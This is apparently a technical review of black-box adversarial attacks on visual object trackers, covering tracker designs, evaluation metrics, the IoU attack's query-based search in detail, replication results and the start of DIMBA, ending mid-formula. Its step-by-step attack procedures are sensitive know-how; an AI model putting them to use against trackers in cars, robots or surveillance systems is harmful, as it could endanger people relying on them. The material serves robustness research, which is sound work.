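# Black-box attacks on visual trackers: queries, and transfer between tracker families

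## How visual trackers work and how attacks on them are measured

Visual object tracking means following one object through a video. Someone marks the object with a box in the first frame, and a program called a single-object tracker outputs a box around it in every later frame. The tracker gets no other description of the object, so the same program must be able to follow a cyclist, a drone or a coffee cup. Robots, driverless cars, surveillance systems and sports analysts use such programs.

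Today's trackers are neural networks, which can fail badly on a picture that someone has deliberately altered, even if a person cannot see the change. Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, and applying one is an adversarial attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the internals of the tracker under attack, called the victim tracker. The attacker can either feed frames to the victim tracker and learn from the boxes it returns, or build the perturbation on another model and hope it also works on the victim tracker.

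### One frame through a tracker

For each new frame, most trackers search only part of the picture, a crop around the last box they reported. This crop is called the search region. The tracker also keeps a record of the object, usually an image patch from the first frame, called the template. It puts a new box where the search region best matches this record. That box is the output for the frame, and the tracker crops the next search region around it.

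An attacker can exploit that last step. Suppose the object is 50 pixels wide and stands still, and the search region is a 200-pixel square centred on the last box. A perturbation pushes the box 70 pixels to the right. The next crop moves by the same amount but still contains the object, so a tracker left alone would probably recover. If the attacker pushes the box another 70 pixels, the crop after that contains no part of the object, and the tracker fails even if that frame is clean. The limited search region also protects a tracker whose last box was right. *IoU Attack* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives this limit as one reason why attacks designed for single images do poorly on video.

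Errors can also carry over through the tracker's stored record of the object. Many trackers update this record as they run, using crops around their own predicted boxes, so a box on the background adds background to the record. Whether the tracker recovers depends on its design. A short-term tracker does not search for an object it has lost, whereas a long-term tracker such as LTMU has a separate module for finding it again.

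### What the tracker families expose

A Siamese tracker passes the template z and the search region x through one shared network φ and slides the template's features over those of the search region, φ(z) ⋆ φ(x). High values mark places that resemble the template. SiamFC, the first of these trackers, uses only this similarity map. SiamRPN and its deeper successor SiamRPN++ also produce candidate boxes. For each box, a classification output gives the probability that it holds the object, and a regression output corrects its position and size. SiamCAR (2020) drops the pre-set candidates and makes both predictions directly at every position. An attacker with access to the network can target the template, which normally stays fixed for the whole video, and the network's many intermediate values.

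Discriminative trackers learn a filter that separates the target object from its background, and keep updating it as they run. DiMP (2019) produces a map of where the object's centre is likely to be, then a second component refines the bounding box. PrDiMP (2020) has the same two parts but predicts probability densities to allow for imprecise annotations. An attacker has to fool a filter that changes from frame to frame, but can also use the updates to make an error persist.

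In a transformer tracker, attention relates the template to the search region. MixFormer (2022) cuts both into small patches. For a search patch with query vector q, it computes softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where K and V stack the keys and values of all patches from the template and search region, and d is the length of a key. Each search patch thus becomes a mixture of patches from both, weighted by how closely they match it. *LoopTrack* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the now dominant "one-stream" form, of which OSTrack (2022) and SUTrack (2025) are examples. A single stack of attention blocks both extracts features and compares the template with the search region, and a prediction head then turns the search features into a box. ROMTrack and SeqTrack, both from 2023, also output one box, with SeqTrack generating its coordinates one at a time. TransT (2021), an early exception, uses attention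 but keeps separate classification and regression outputs, as a Siamese tracker does.

This difference in outputs determines which older attacks can run. *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) tried to apply published attacks to seven trackers. SPARK and RTAA, which follow the tracker's gradients and need the classification and regression outputs of candidates, could be applied to SiamRPN, DaSiamRPN and TransT. They could not be applied to DiMP, PrDiMP, ROMTrack or MixFormerM, a MixFormer variant that also outlines the object. The IoU attack, a trial-and-error method that reads only the predicted boxes, could be applied to all seven. These results don't show that the other four trackers are robust, because the two gradient attacks failed to apply only for lack of the outputs their loss functions use.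 An attacker who holds the weights could write a new loss on the final box.

The strongest trackers of 2026 do not fit neatly into any of these families. *SAM3RL* (Čížek, Straka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92% of the entries to that year's VOTS tracking challenge derive from the Segment Anything Models (SAM), a series of segmentation networks. SAM 2 and SAM 3 outline the object pixel by pixel, and when a benchmark needs a box, it scores the tightest one around the outline. Instead of a single template, SAM 2 keeps a memory bank of seven frames: the marked first frame and the six most recent ones. It stores the recent frames with its own predictions, so it uses any wrong outline as evidence for the next frame. SAM 3 filters what it stores by its own confidence that the object is present.

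### How large a perturbation is

Write x for the pixel values of a frame, from 0 to 255, and δ for what the attacker adds, so that the tracker receives x + δ. Three norms measure δ:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.
- L1 is the sum of all the absolute changes.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares.

An attack that is small in one norm may be large in another, and papers do not all use the same norm. For example, a crop of 100 by 100 pixels with three colour channels has 30,000 values. Changing every value by 2 gives an L-infinity norm of 2, an L1 norm of 60,000 and an L2 norm of about 346, and hardly anyone would notice. Changing one value by 200 gives 200 in all three norms and leaves a visible dot.

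The limit on the L-infinity norm is usually written ε. SPARK and RTAA both use ε = 10 in their original settings, about 4% of the pixel range. SPARK applies the limit only to the current step, then adds the summed perturbations of up to 30 earlier frames, so the total can exceed ε. When Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran SPARK with ε at only 2.55, seven search regions in one short video were still heavily and visibly distorted.

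They measured the distortion by SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two images by local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 when they are identical. Those seven regions scored below 0.5. SSIM is closer than the norms to what a viewer notices, so reporting it with the success score helps show whether a stronger attack is also easier to see. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking*, tested their attack, AMGA, with different amounts of smoothing. It lowered the success score of SiamRPN++ (defined below) by 0.259 at an SSIM of 0.851, and by 0.219 at an SSIM of 0.906, where the distortion was harder to see.

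### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the tracker's architecture and weights and can compute how each pixel influences the output. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the tracker's confidence values and estimates the same influence from how they change. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final decision. A tracker's decision is a box that can shift by a few pixels, so it gives the attacker more information than an image classifier's label, which either changes or doesn't. The attacker can therefore tell whether a change to the input helped long before the tracker loses its object. Each use of the victim tracker to see its output is a query. A query covers one frame in some attacks and a whole clip in others, so query counts from different papers must be converted to the same unit before they are compared.

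A transfer attack can work without querying the victim tracker. The attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they already have, and applies it unchanged to the victim. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026), a study of attacks on SAM 2-based trackers, tests transfer this way. The surrogate does not have to be a tracker; Tian and colleagues, for example, use ordinary image classifiers.

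These labels describe how someone uses an attack, so the same attack can have different labels in different papers. The Cooling-Shrinking Attack (CSA) trains its perturbation generators on SiamRPN++. Jia and colleagues list it as white-box because SiamRPN++ is also the tracker they attack. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues list it as black-box because they apply its perturbations to other trackers. SPARK has the opposite labels: Jia and colleagues list it as a transferred black-box attack, and Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues list it as white-box. Anyone comparing two "black-box" figures therefore needs to check which model the gradients came from.

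Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack looks for a small perturbation δ that makes B(x + δ) overlap as little as possible with the correct box, where B(x) is the box the tracker outputs on frame x. The attacker has no annotations beyond the first frame, so in practice B(x), the output on the clean frame, is used as the correct box. A targeted attack looks for a δ that brings B(x + δ) as close as possible to a box B* chosen by the attacker, or to a chosen path of boxes. Targeted attacks are harder because very few boxes are close to B*, while almost any wrong box is enough for an untargeted attack.

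### The scores

Nearly every measure starts from intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two share 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At a shift of 50 pixels, it falls to 0.33. An IoU of 0.5, a common threshold for calling a frame correct, corresponds here to a shift of a third of the object's width. Kristan, Matas and colleagues (2015), in *A Novel Performance Evaluation Methodology for Single-Target Trackers*, point out that boxes at this threshold still fit their objects quite well, so a tracker that scores just below 0.5 on a frame has hardly lost the object.

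The success score avoids picking a single threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots, for each threshold τ between 0 and 1, the share of frames whose IoU exceeds τ. Average overlap, the main score on the GOT-10k benchmark, is the mean IoU over all frames. *Visual object tracking performance measures revisited* (Čehovin, Leonardis and Kristan, 2015) proved that the two scores are equal. A frame with IoU φ counts as a success for every τ below φ and for none above it, so it contributes φ to the area before averaging over frames. Four frames with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 score 0.575 either way. The success rate at one fixed threshold is a different measure. For the same four frames, it is 0.75 at τ = 0.5 and 0.5 at τ = 0.75.

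On LaSOT, a benchmark of long videos, Tian and colleagues measured success scores of 0.495 for SiamRPN++ and 0.691 for OSTrack without any attack. Čížek and colleagues report 0.759 for SAM 3 and 0.784 for their own extension of it. Much of the attack literature still targets SiamRPN++.

Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box lies within a set distance of the true centre, typically 20 pixels. It does not depend on the size of the predicted box. A 20-pixel error that is trivial on a bus filling the screen would miss a distant bird completely, so some benchmarks also report precision normalised by the target's size.

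Expected average overlap, the summary score of the older VOT challenges (a yearly tracking competition), combines overlap with the number of times the tracker loses its object. *Beyond standard benchmarks* (2016) defines it as an estimate of the average overlap a tracker would reach on a typical short video without any reset, although VOT did reset trackers.

### Restarts

OTB100, LaSOT and GOT-10k use one-pass evaluation, in which the tracker starts once and runs to the end of the video, even if it loses the target. Under the classic VOT rules, as Kristan and colleagues describe them, the system records a failure when the IoU drops to zero and restarts the tracker with the true box five frames later. The next ten frames do not count towards accuracy, because restarting with the true box inflates the overlap.

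If a tracker holds an IoU of 0.8 on a 1,000-frame video until an attack makes it lose the target permanently at frame 100, one-pass evaluation gives an average overlap of about 0.08. If the attack succeeds at frame 900 instead, the average is 0.72. The VOT rules restart the tracker after a failure, so if the attack does not succeed again, both cases count as one failure with an accuracy of 0.8. An attack therefore lowers a one-pass score more by succeeding early, and a restart-based score more by succeeding repeatedly.

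The same attack on the same tracker can therefore produce different numbers on different benchmarks. For one attack on SiamRPN++, Jia and colleagues report a 69% fall in expected average overlap on VOT2018 and a 28% fall in success score on OTB100. The benchmarks also use different videos, so the protocol doesn't explain the whole gap, but the larger fall isn't evidence of a stronger attack. The choice of benchmark also affects how trackers compare on clean video. DiMP and LTMU score almost the same on OTB100, at 0.671 and 0.672, but on VOT2018 DiMP scores 0.427 and LTMU only 0.195. Jia and colleagues attribute this to LTMU's re-detection module, which triggers extra restarts.

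"VOT" also refers to more than one protocol. From 2020, the short-term challenge started trackers from fixed anchor frames and measured robustness as the fraction of the video tracked successfully. Robustness had previously been a count of failures, so higher values used to mean worse tracking. The VOTS challenges dropped restarts. Under the rules in *The First Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2023 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2023), a tracker starts once, in the first frame, and its quality score is the average overlap, with full marks for correctly reporting that the object has left the picture.

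Accuracy under a VOT protocol can rise during an attack. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran the IoU attack on TransT-SEG, a version of TransT that also outlines the object. On VOT2022, box accuracy rose from 0.472 to 0.495 while robustness fell from 0.772 to 0.569. Accuracy covers only the frames in which the tracker still has its object, so the attack most likely removed the difficult frames from the average.

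### The random-noise control

Any noise makes a picture harder to read, so a tracker may fail on a perturbed video just because the image quality is worse. Running the tracker a third time, on frames with random noise of the same strength as the attack, separates this effect from that of the attack's optimisation. The drop from the clean score to the random-noise score comes from degraded image quality, and only the further drop to the attacked score comes from the optimisation.

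The table gives this comparison for the IoU attack on VOT2018 (expected average overlap) and for AMGA on GOT-10k (average overlap). The last column divides the loss under random noise by the loss under attack. This ratio is a rough guide, since the two effects may not be additive.

| Source and attack | Victim tracker | Clean | Random noise | Attack | Noise loss as share of attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
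| Jia and colleagues, IoU attack | SiamRPN++ | 0.413 | 0.301 | 0.129 | 39% |
| | DiMP | 0.427 | 0.363 | 0.248 | 36% |
| Tian and colleagues, AMGA | SiamRPN++ | 0.512 | 0.481 | 0.403 | 28% |
| | DiMP | 0.606 | 0.512 | 0.424 | 52% |
| | TransT | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.586 | 73% |
| | OSTrack | 0.708 | 0.645 | 0.491 | 29% |
| | SeqTrack | 0.745 | 0.673 | 0.512 | 31% |

The attack beats random noise in every row, so the optimisation helps, but how much varies widely. AMGA lowers TransT's average overlap by 0.137, but the random-noise control alone lowers it by 0.100. TransT's sensitivity to noise also varies. On LaSOT, the same kind of noise lowers its success score by only 0.001, while the attack lowers it by 0.184.

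A noise control is useful only if the noise matches the attack in strength. A gradient-sign attack tends to push most pixels to the permitted limit, while Gaussian noise with the same maximum leaves most pixels nearly unchanged and so has a much smaller L2 norm. Matching the noise in L-infinity alone would therefore make the attack look better than it is. Many comparisons have no noise control. The GOT-10k comparison by Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues, which covers all three tracker families, reports only clean and attacked scores, so the drop between them is an upper limit on what the optimisation achieved.

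## Searching for a perturbation with only the tracker's box

An attacker who sees only a tracker's boxes cannot compute which pixels matter, but can alter a frame, look at the box the tracker returns, and keep the alterations that moved it. The IoU attack, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021, turns this trial and error into a systematic search. It descends from the Boundary Attack on image classifiers, and Jia and colleagues credit an implementation of that attack in their code.

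### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) considers an attacker who sees only a classifier's final label. Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A photo that the classifier labels "tiger cat" sits inside a region of images that all get that label. The attacker wants a point outside that region that is as close to the photo as possible.

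The attacker learns nothing from small random changes to the photo, because the label stays the same until the image crosses the boundary. The Boundary Attack therefore starts on the other side of the boundary. The attacker draws every pixel at random between 0 and 255, checks that the classifier doesn't label the result a tiger cat, and then moves the image in steps towards the photo.

Each round of the walk has two moves. The attacker first steps sideways by adding random noise whose length is a fraction δ of the current distance to the photo. They then project the result back onto the sphere around the photo, so that the distance stays the same. If the label is still wrong, they step towards the photo by a fraction ε of the distance and check again. They keep a move only if the label stays wrong. The sideways moves let the attacker follow the boundary to places where the boundary is closer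 to the photo.

The attacker tunes both step lengths during the walk. Where the boundary is roughly flat, about half of all random sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attacker shortens δ if far fewer do, because the steps are too large, and lengthens it if half or more do. They adjust ε according to its own success rate. ε has to shrink as the walk nears the photo, and the walk has converged when ε reaches zero.

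The Boundary Attack's perturbations are about as small as those of attacks that use gradients. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, Brendel and colleagues measured a median squared change of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel value. Two gradient attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, reached 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million runs of the classifier per image to converge, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop much earlier.

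Later work on classifiers has mostly tried to use fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) drops the precise search for the boundary along each direction. Its attacker tries two directions at the same distance and, if only one makes the classifier fail, keeps that one. The IoU attack also compares candidates at equal distance, but it uses the tracker's box, which gives more information than a label.

### From a label to an overlap

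A single-object tracker outputs no class label, but that alone would not rule out the Boundary Attack, which needs only a yes-or-no test and one image that passes it. An attacker could count a frame as fooled when the new box has an IoU below 0.5 with the old one, and run the attack's full random walk on every frame.

Counting each candidate only as a success or a failure would discard most of the information in the box. A candidate that lowers the IoU to 0.95 and one that lowers it to 0.55 would both count as failures, although the second is close to succeeding. The search would also be very slow, because at 1.2 million runs per frame, a 1,000-frame video would take 1.2 billion runs.

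Jia and colleagues score each new box by its IoU with the box the tracker outputs on the clean frame. Even a small change to that frame is then informative, so they can search in the opposite direction from the Boundary Attack. They start at the clean frame with little or no noise and increase the noise until the box has moved far enough.

### One frame, step by step

Write I₀ for the clean frame and I_k for the altered frame after k rounds.

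1. The attacker runs the tracker on I₀ and records its box. They also make a heavy-noise image H by adding strong uniform noise to the frame, so that the tracker's box on H overlaps the clean box very little.
2. They draw N random Gaussian noise patterns and keep n patterns η that satisfy d(I₀, I_k + η) = d(I₀, I_k), where d is the pixel-wise distance between two images. This is the tangential step.
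3. They run the tracker on all n candidates and keep the one whose box has the lowest overlap score.
4. They move this candidate a little towards H, which is the normal step: I_{k+1} = (I_k + η) + ε·ψ(H, I_k + η). Here ψ is the change that leads from the candidate towards H, and the attacker adjusts ε so that the overlap score falls.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the score drops below a set threshold or the noise reaches a set maximum.

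Without the equal-distance condition in step 2, the attacker would often just pick the noisiest candidate, because more noise tends to lower the overlap whatever its pattern. The condition is easy to meet. In a space with so many dimensions, a random pattern is almost always nearly at right angles to the noise already present, so adding a small one barely changes the total norm. If the existing noise has an L2 norm of 300 and the new pattern has a norm of 30, the total is about √(300² + 30²) ≈ 301.5.

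The image H gives the search a general direction. The overlap tends to fall as the noise grows along the straight line from I₀ to H, but other routes usually lower it with less noise. The search uses the tangential step to look for a better pattern at the current noise level, and the normal step to lower the overlap further by adding a little noise. On the first attacked frame, the search starts at I₀, where the distance is zero and the equal-distance condition permits no change, so the first noise has to come from a step towards H.

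Step 3 also requires more access than seeing the tracker's output. The attacker must be able to run the tracker repeatedly on one frame before it moves on to the next, because each candidate must be tested with the tracker in the same state and with the same search region.

The two stopping rules determine how strong the attack is. In their re-run, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues give the original noise limit as 10,000 and describe it as a limit on the L1 norm. Jia and colleagues measure their perturbations in L2, however, and 10,000 is more plausible as an L2 limit. A colour frame of 1280 by 720 pixels has about 2.8 million values. An L1 norm of 10,000 would allow an average change of 0.004 per value, too small to affect any tracker, while an L2 norm of 10,000 allows a typical change of about 6. If the limit is on the L2 norm of the whole frame, it is looser on smaller frames, allowing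 a typical change of about 10 at 640 by 480 pixels.

When the search on a frame ends, the attacker multiplies the resulting noise by a weight α, adds it to the next frame, and starts the next search from there. Neighbouring frames look alike, so noise that misled the tracker once has a good chance of doing so again. The attacker leaves the first frame, which contains the marked object, unchanged.

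### What the overlap score measures

The score in steps 3 to 5 combines two overlaps:

S = λ·S_spatial + (1 − λ)·S_temporal

S_spatial is the IoU between the candidate's box and the tracker's box on the same frame without noise. S_temporal is the IoU between the candidate's box and the tracker's box on the previous frame, also without noise. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues don't state the value they used, so the following example uses 0.5 as an illustration.

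Suppose all boxes are 40 by 40 pixels and at the same height. The clean box starts at x = 100 and the previous one at x = 96, so the object is moving slowly to the right. One candidate puts the box at x = 110, another at x = 90. Each is 10 pixels from the clean box and overlaps it by a width of 30 pixels, so both have a spatial IoU of 30/50 = 0.60. The temporal IoU is 26/54 = 0.48 for the box at 110, which is 14 pixels from the previous box, and 34/46 = 0.74 for the box at 90, which is only 6 pixels from it. The scores are therefore 0.54 and 0.67, and the attacker keeps the candidate at 110.

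The temporal term can also outweigh a small difference in the spatial one. A box at x = 109 has a spatial IoU of 0.63, higher than that of the box at 90, but its score is still lower, at 0.57. If the object stands still, the previous and clean boxes coincide, so the two terms are equal and λ makes no difference.

This preference may not help the attacker. In the example, the term favours a box that runs ahead of the object. If the object keeps moving at 4 pixels per frame, its next box starts at x = 104. The chosen box at 110 overlaps that next box by 0.74, while the rejected box at 90 would overlap it by only 0.48. For steady motion, the term can therefore favour the error that the tracker recovers from more easily. The argument for the term is that trackers rely on boxes moving smoothly, so an attack that breaks this smoothness should do more damage over time. An experiment is needed to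 determine which effect is larger.

### How much damage it does

Jia and colleagues attacked SiamRPN++, DiMP and the long-term tracker LTMU. The table's scores come from the full set they published with their code. Each cell gives the score on clean video, under random noise as strong as the attack, and under the attack. NFS30 is a set of 100 videos at 30 frames per second. VOT2018-LT has 35 videos averaging 4,200 frames each, and its F-score combines precision and recall at the best confidence threshold.

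| Tracker | VOT2018, expected average overlap | OTB100, success | NFS30, success | VOT2018-LT, F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.413 / 0.301 / 0.129 | 0.695 / 0.631 / 0.499 | 0.509 / 0.466 / 0.394 | 0.625 / 0.553 / 0.453 |
| DiMP | 0.427 / 0.363 / 0.248 | 0.671 / 0.659 / 0.592 | 0.614 / 0.591 / 0.545 | 0.609 / 0.555 / 0.443 |
| LTMU | 0.195 / 0.178 / 0.120 | 0.672 / 0.622 / 0.517 | 0.631 / 0.579 / 0.462 | 0.691 / 0.657 / 0.589 |

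The attack lowers tracking scores more than random noise does in all twelve comparisons, usually two to four times as much. The largest relative gap is for DiMP on OTB100, where noise lowers the score by 0.012 and the attack lowers it by 0.079.

On VOT2018, most of the damage comes from trackers losing the object rather than drawing less accurate boxes. SiamRPN++ lost its object 51 times on clean video, 78 times under random noise and 250 times under attack, while its accuracy fell only from 0.602 to 0.568.

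DiMP's losses rose less, from 31 to 85, but its accuracy fell twice as far, from 0.574 to 0.507. On VOT2019 its accuracy fell by 16.5%, the largest percentage drop of any tracker in these tests. The attack seems to make DiMP's boxes less accurate even where it cannot make the tracker lose the object.

### Does DiMP resist better?

DiMP is clearly more robust to the attack than SiamRPN++ and LTMU on OTB100 and NFS30. The attack lowers its success score on OTB100 by 12%, compared with 28% for SiamRPN++ and 23% for LTMU, and the NFS30 results are similar. On VOT2018, DiMP's expected average overlap falls by 42%, compared with 69% for SiamRPN++ and 39% for LTMU. DiMP has no advantage on the long videos, where its F-score falls by 27%, as much as that of SiamRPN++.

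Jia and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a possible reason is that DiMP updates its filter during the video, while SiamRPN++ keeps its template fixed. A perturbation that fools SiamRPN++ once should therefore keep working, while one that fools DiMP might stop working after the next update.

If this were the main reason, reusing the last frame's noise should help the attacker more against SiamRPN++ than against DiMP, but it helped more against DiMP. Without reuse, the attacked SiamRPN++ scored 0.005 higher on VOT2018 and 0.007 higher on VOT2016, while the attacked DiMP scored 0.013 and 0.039 higher, so old noise evidently still works on DiMP after its updates.

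The evidence better supports another explanation, that DiMP may tolerate noise well. Random noise lowers its success score on OTB100 by 0.012, compared with 0.064 for SiamRPN++ and 0.050 for LTMU. Noise tolerance can't be the whole explanation, because the additional loss from the search is also smaller for DiMP on that benchmark, 0.067 against 0.132 for SiamRPN++. But when noise has little effect on a tracker, the candidates' boxes will differ less from one another, which gives the attacker less information to guide the search.

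The results are probably more even on the long videos because DiMP lacks a re-detection module like LTMU's. Over thousands of frames the attacker gets many chances, and one success can disrupt tracking for the rest of the video. LTMU lost the least on these videos, at 15%.

The re-run by Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues suggests that the discriminative design helps only modestly against the attack. On GOT-10k, the attack lowered DiMP's average overlap by 8.8%, compared with 10.3% for SiamRPN and 17.7% for DaSiamRPN, two older Siamese trackers. The gap between DiMP and SiamRPN is too small to support a strong claim about the design.

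### What the temporal term and the reuse add

Jia and colleagues also ran the attack without the temporal term and, separately, without reusing the previous frame's noise. The scores are expected average overlap on VOT2018 and VOT2016, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Tracker | No attack | Without temporal term | Without reuse | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.413 / 0.461 | 0.149 / 0.189 | 0.134 / 0.190 | 0.129 / 0.183 |
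| DiMP | 0.427 / 0.449 | 0.257 / 0.275 | 0.261 / 0.295 | 0.248 / 0.256 |
| LTMU | 0.195 / 0.236 | 0.147 / 0.184 | 0.150 / 0.189 | 0.120 / 0.170 |

The full attack does the most damage in every comparison, so the temporal term helps on average, whatever its effect on an object in steady motion. But the term adds little against SiamRPN++, where the attack without it still does 93% of the full damage on VOT2018 and 98% on VOT2016. Reuse adds just as little against this tracker, so the plain search on each frame, guided by the spatial overlap, causes nearly all the damage.

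The attack on LTMU depends more on the two additions. Removing either one reduces its effect on VOT2018 by more than a third. Perhaps the attack has to be more consistent from frame to frame against a tracker that can find its object again, and the additions are meant to provide that consistency.

The table has no row with both additions removed, so if each partly makes up for the absence of the other, their joint contribution is larger than it appears here. The table also gives only one score per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. Because the search is random, a difference of 0.005 might disappear with a different random seed.

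### Against other attacks on SiamRPN++

Jia and colleagues compared four methods on OTB100, including CSA (introduced in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* by Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) and a transferred version of SPARK. The universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern, designed for image classifiers, that Jia and colleagues added to every frame. The last row, calculated from their OTB100 scores, gives the effect of random noise for comparison. Drops are in points out of 100.

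| Method | What the attacker uses | Success drop | Precision drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | The network of SiamRPN++ | 37.2 | 44.3 |
| IoU attack | Its boxes | 19.6 | 26.1 |
| SPARK, transferred | Another model | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Universal perturbation | An image classifier | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Random noise as strong as the IoU attack | Nothing | 6.4 | 8.7 |

The IoU attack is about half as effective as CSA, which has full knowledge of the network, and about three times as effective as SPARK used by transfer. Transferred SPARK lowers success barely more than random noise does, and it lowers precision much less than noise does. The universal perturbation, the other black-box attack, lowers both measures less than noise does.

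This doesn't necessarily make SPARK or the universal pattern useless. The comparison doesn't list the size of each perturbation, and either may have used much less noise than the IoU attack. At equal strength, the IoU attack's lead over them might shrink. The comparison does establish that the IoU attack leads random noise of the same strength by 13 points of success.

SPARK's weak result is also due to the transfer rather than the method. *SPARK* (2019) introduced the attack for SiamRPN-type trackers whose gradients the attacker can use. *LRR* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a study of a defence, ran SPARK's released code against SiamRPN++. Precision on OTB100 fell by 21.6 points, from 91.4 to 69.8, which is eight times the 2.7-point drop from the transferred version.

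CSA's lead over the IoU attack depends on whether it can alter the search region. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024) lists OTB100 success scores of 0.324 when CSA alters both the template and the search region, 0.349 for the search region alone and 0.527 for the template alone. It lists 0.499 for the IoU attack, the same as in the original paper. An attacker who has full knowledge of the network but can alter only the template would therefore do slightly worse than one who sees only the tracker's boxes but can alter every later frame.

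### What happened when others ran it

Chen and colleagues also ran the IoU attack on SiamRPN++, using the released code with its default settings and averaging three trials. On OTB100, precision fell from 91.4 to 75.9, a drop of 15.5 points compared with 26.1 in the original paper. On VOT2019, expected average overlap fell from 0.277 to 0.153, a 45% drop compared with 57% in the original. On NFS30, however, precision dropped by 17.9 points, slightly more than the original 15.5. The attack clearly works when other researchers run it, but its strength on any one benchmark is very uncertain. Random starts could explain some of the discrepancy, as could differences between the released settings and those used for the published tables.

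In the same tests, the IoU attack was the weakest of four on OTB100. CSA, SPARK and RTAA reduced SiamRPN++'s precision to 47.2, 69.8 and 32.7, respectively. All three benefit from gradients, so the gap is roughly how much effectiveness an attack loses when it has access only to the tracker's boxes.

Chen and colleagues tested on NFS at 30 and 240 frames per second but don't discuss how the results compare. The IoU attack lowered precision by 30% at the low rate and by only 8% at the high rate. With a smaller version of SiamRPN++, the falls were 46% and 19%. SPARK, by contrast, did more damage at the high rate. At 240 frames per second an object hardly moves between frames, so the two terms of the overlap score nearly coincide and the temporal one adds almost nothing. The ablation suggests that this effect is too small to explain the gap alone. Slower motion also gives the tracker more chances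 to correct a displaced box before the object leaves the search region, which may matter more.

The IoU attack's noise survives mild compression. Saving the frames as JPEG at 90% quality raised precision from 32.7 to 66.1 under RTAA, but only from 75.9 to 77.1 under the IoU attack. The pattern the search finds apparently doesn't depend on the fine detail that compression removes.

### Dependence on the random start

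Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image and always ended at one of two perturbations of similar size. The IoU attack is less dependable. In tests by Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues, it sometimes failed to finish a video within 48 hours. When they stopped it and restarted from different random noise, it moved on to the next video in less than two hours.

The direction of the search probably explains the difference. The Boundary Attack starts with a successful image and only has to make it less noisy, so a bad start can slow the search but not make it fail. The IoU attack starts with an image that doesn't work yet, and its original form limited the noise and overlap but not the number of normal steps. If the steps towards H stop lowering the overlap while the noise is still under its maximum, the attacker can keep adjusting ε for a very long time. In one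 experiment, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues allowed at most ten such steps, which limits the time but may end some searches before they succeed.

Restarts are a nuisance for someone testing a tracker offline. They also make the attack harder to evaluate, because an average over finished runs leaves out the abandoned runs and the queries they used.

### The tracker's own box as the reference

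The attacker lowers the overlap with the tracker's clean prediction, while the benchmarks measure overlap with the true box. These aims agree only while the tracker is right. For example, if the true 40-pixel box starts at x = 100 but the unattacked tracker puts it at x = 120, candidates at x = 100 and x = 140 both have a spatial IoU of 0.33 with the clean box. The spatial term is therefore the same for both, even though the first would put the tracker exactly on its object and the second would make it miss completely.

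Jia and colleagues accept the tracker's box as a substitute for the true one because only the first frame comes with a true box, and because the trackers they attack do well on the benchmarks. This assumption is weakest on difficult video, where the tracker is often wrong before the attack. Some of the attacker's effort then goes into moving boxes that were already off target, which may occasionally help the tracker.

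A successful attack can cause the same problem, because the attacker computes the clean box frame by frame during the attack. If they use the tracker they have already misled, it will search a displaced region, and its "clean" box may lie on the background. The attacker then pushes the box away from the background, possibly back towards the object. Running a second copy of the tracker on the untouched video would avoid this, though its boxes would still be predictions.

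The attack also must alter every frame after the first. Yin, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) object in *DIMBA* that this makes the attack easier to detect, and that its effect depends heavily on the length of the video and the number of queries per frame. They instead put all the noise into the first frame.

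## Query attacks on the first frame and in low frequencies

An attacker can save work by altering only the first frame, as Yin and colleagues do in DIMBA, or by choosing from a smaller set of noise patterns. *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* (Hou, Bao and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, restricting the noise to broad, smooth patterns.

### Heavy noise in the first frame

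The first frame matters more than any other because the tracker uses it to get its template or learn its first filter. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention*, had already altered only this frame to make trackers lose their object later in the video. But their attack uses the tracker's gradients, while a DIMBA attacker sees only the boxes the tracker outputs.

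The user supplies the box in the first frame, so noise added to that frame changes the tracker's output only in later frames. Each query in DIMBA therefore runs the tracker through the whole clip to test one candidate noise pattern, and the attacker needs the video in advance.

From each run, the attacker computes an accuracy A, which is the average IoU, and a robustness term R, which reflects how often the tracker fails. Both give less weight to later frames. The attacker looks for noise that lowers

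0.4 · A\*/A + 0.6 · (R + 1)/(R\* + 1),

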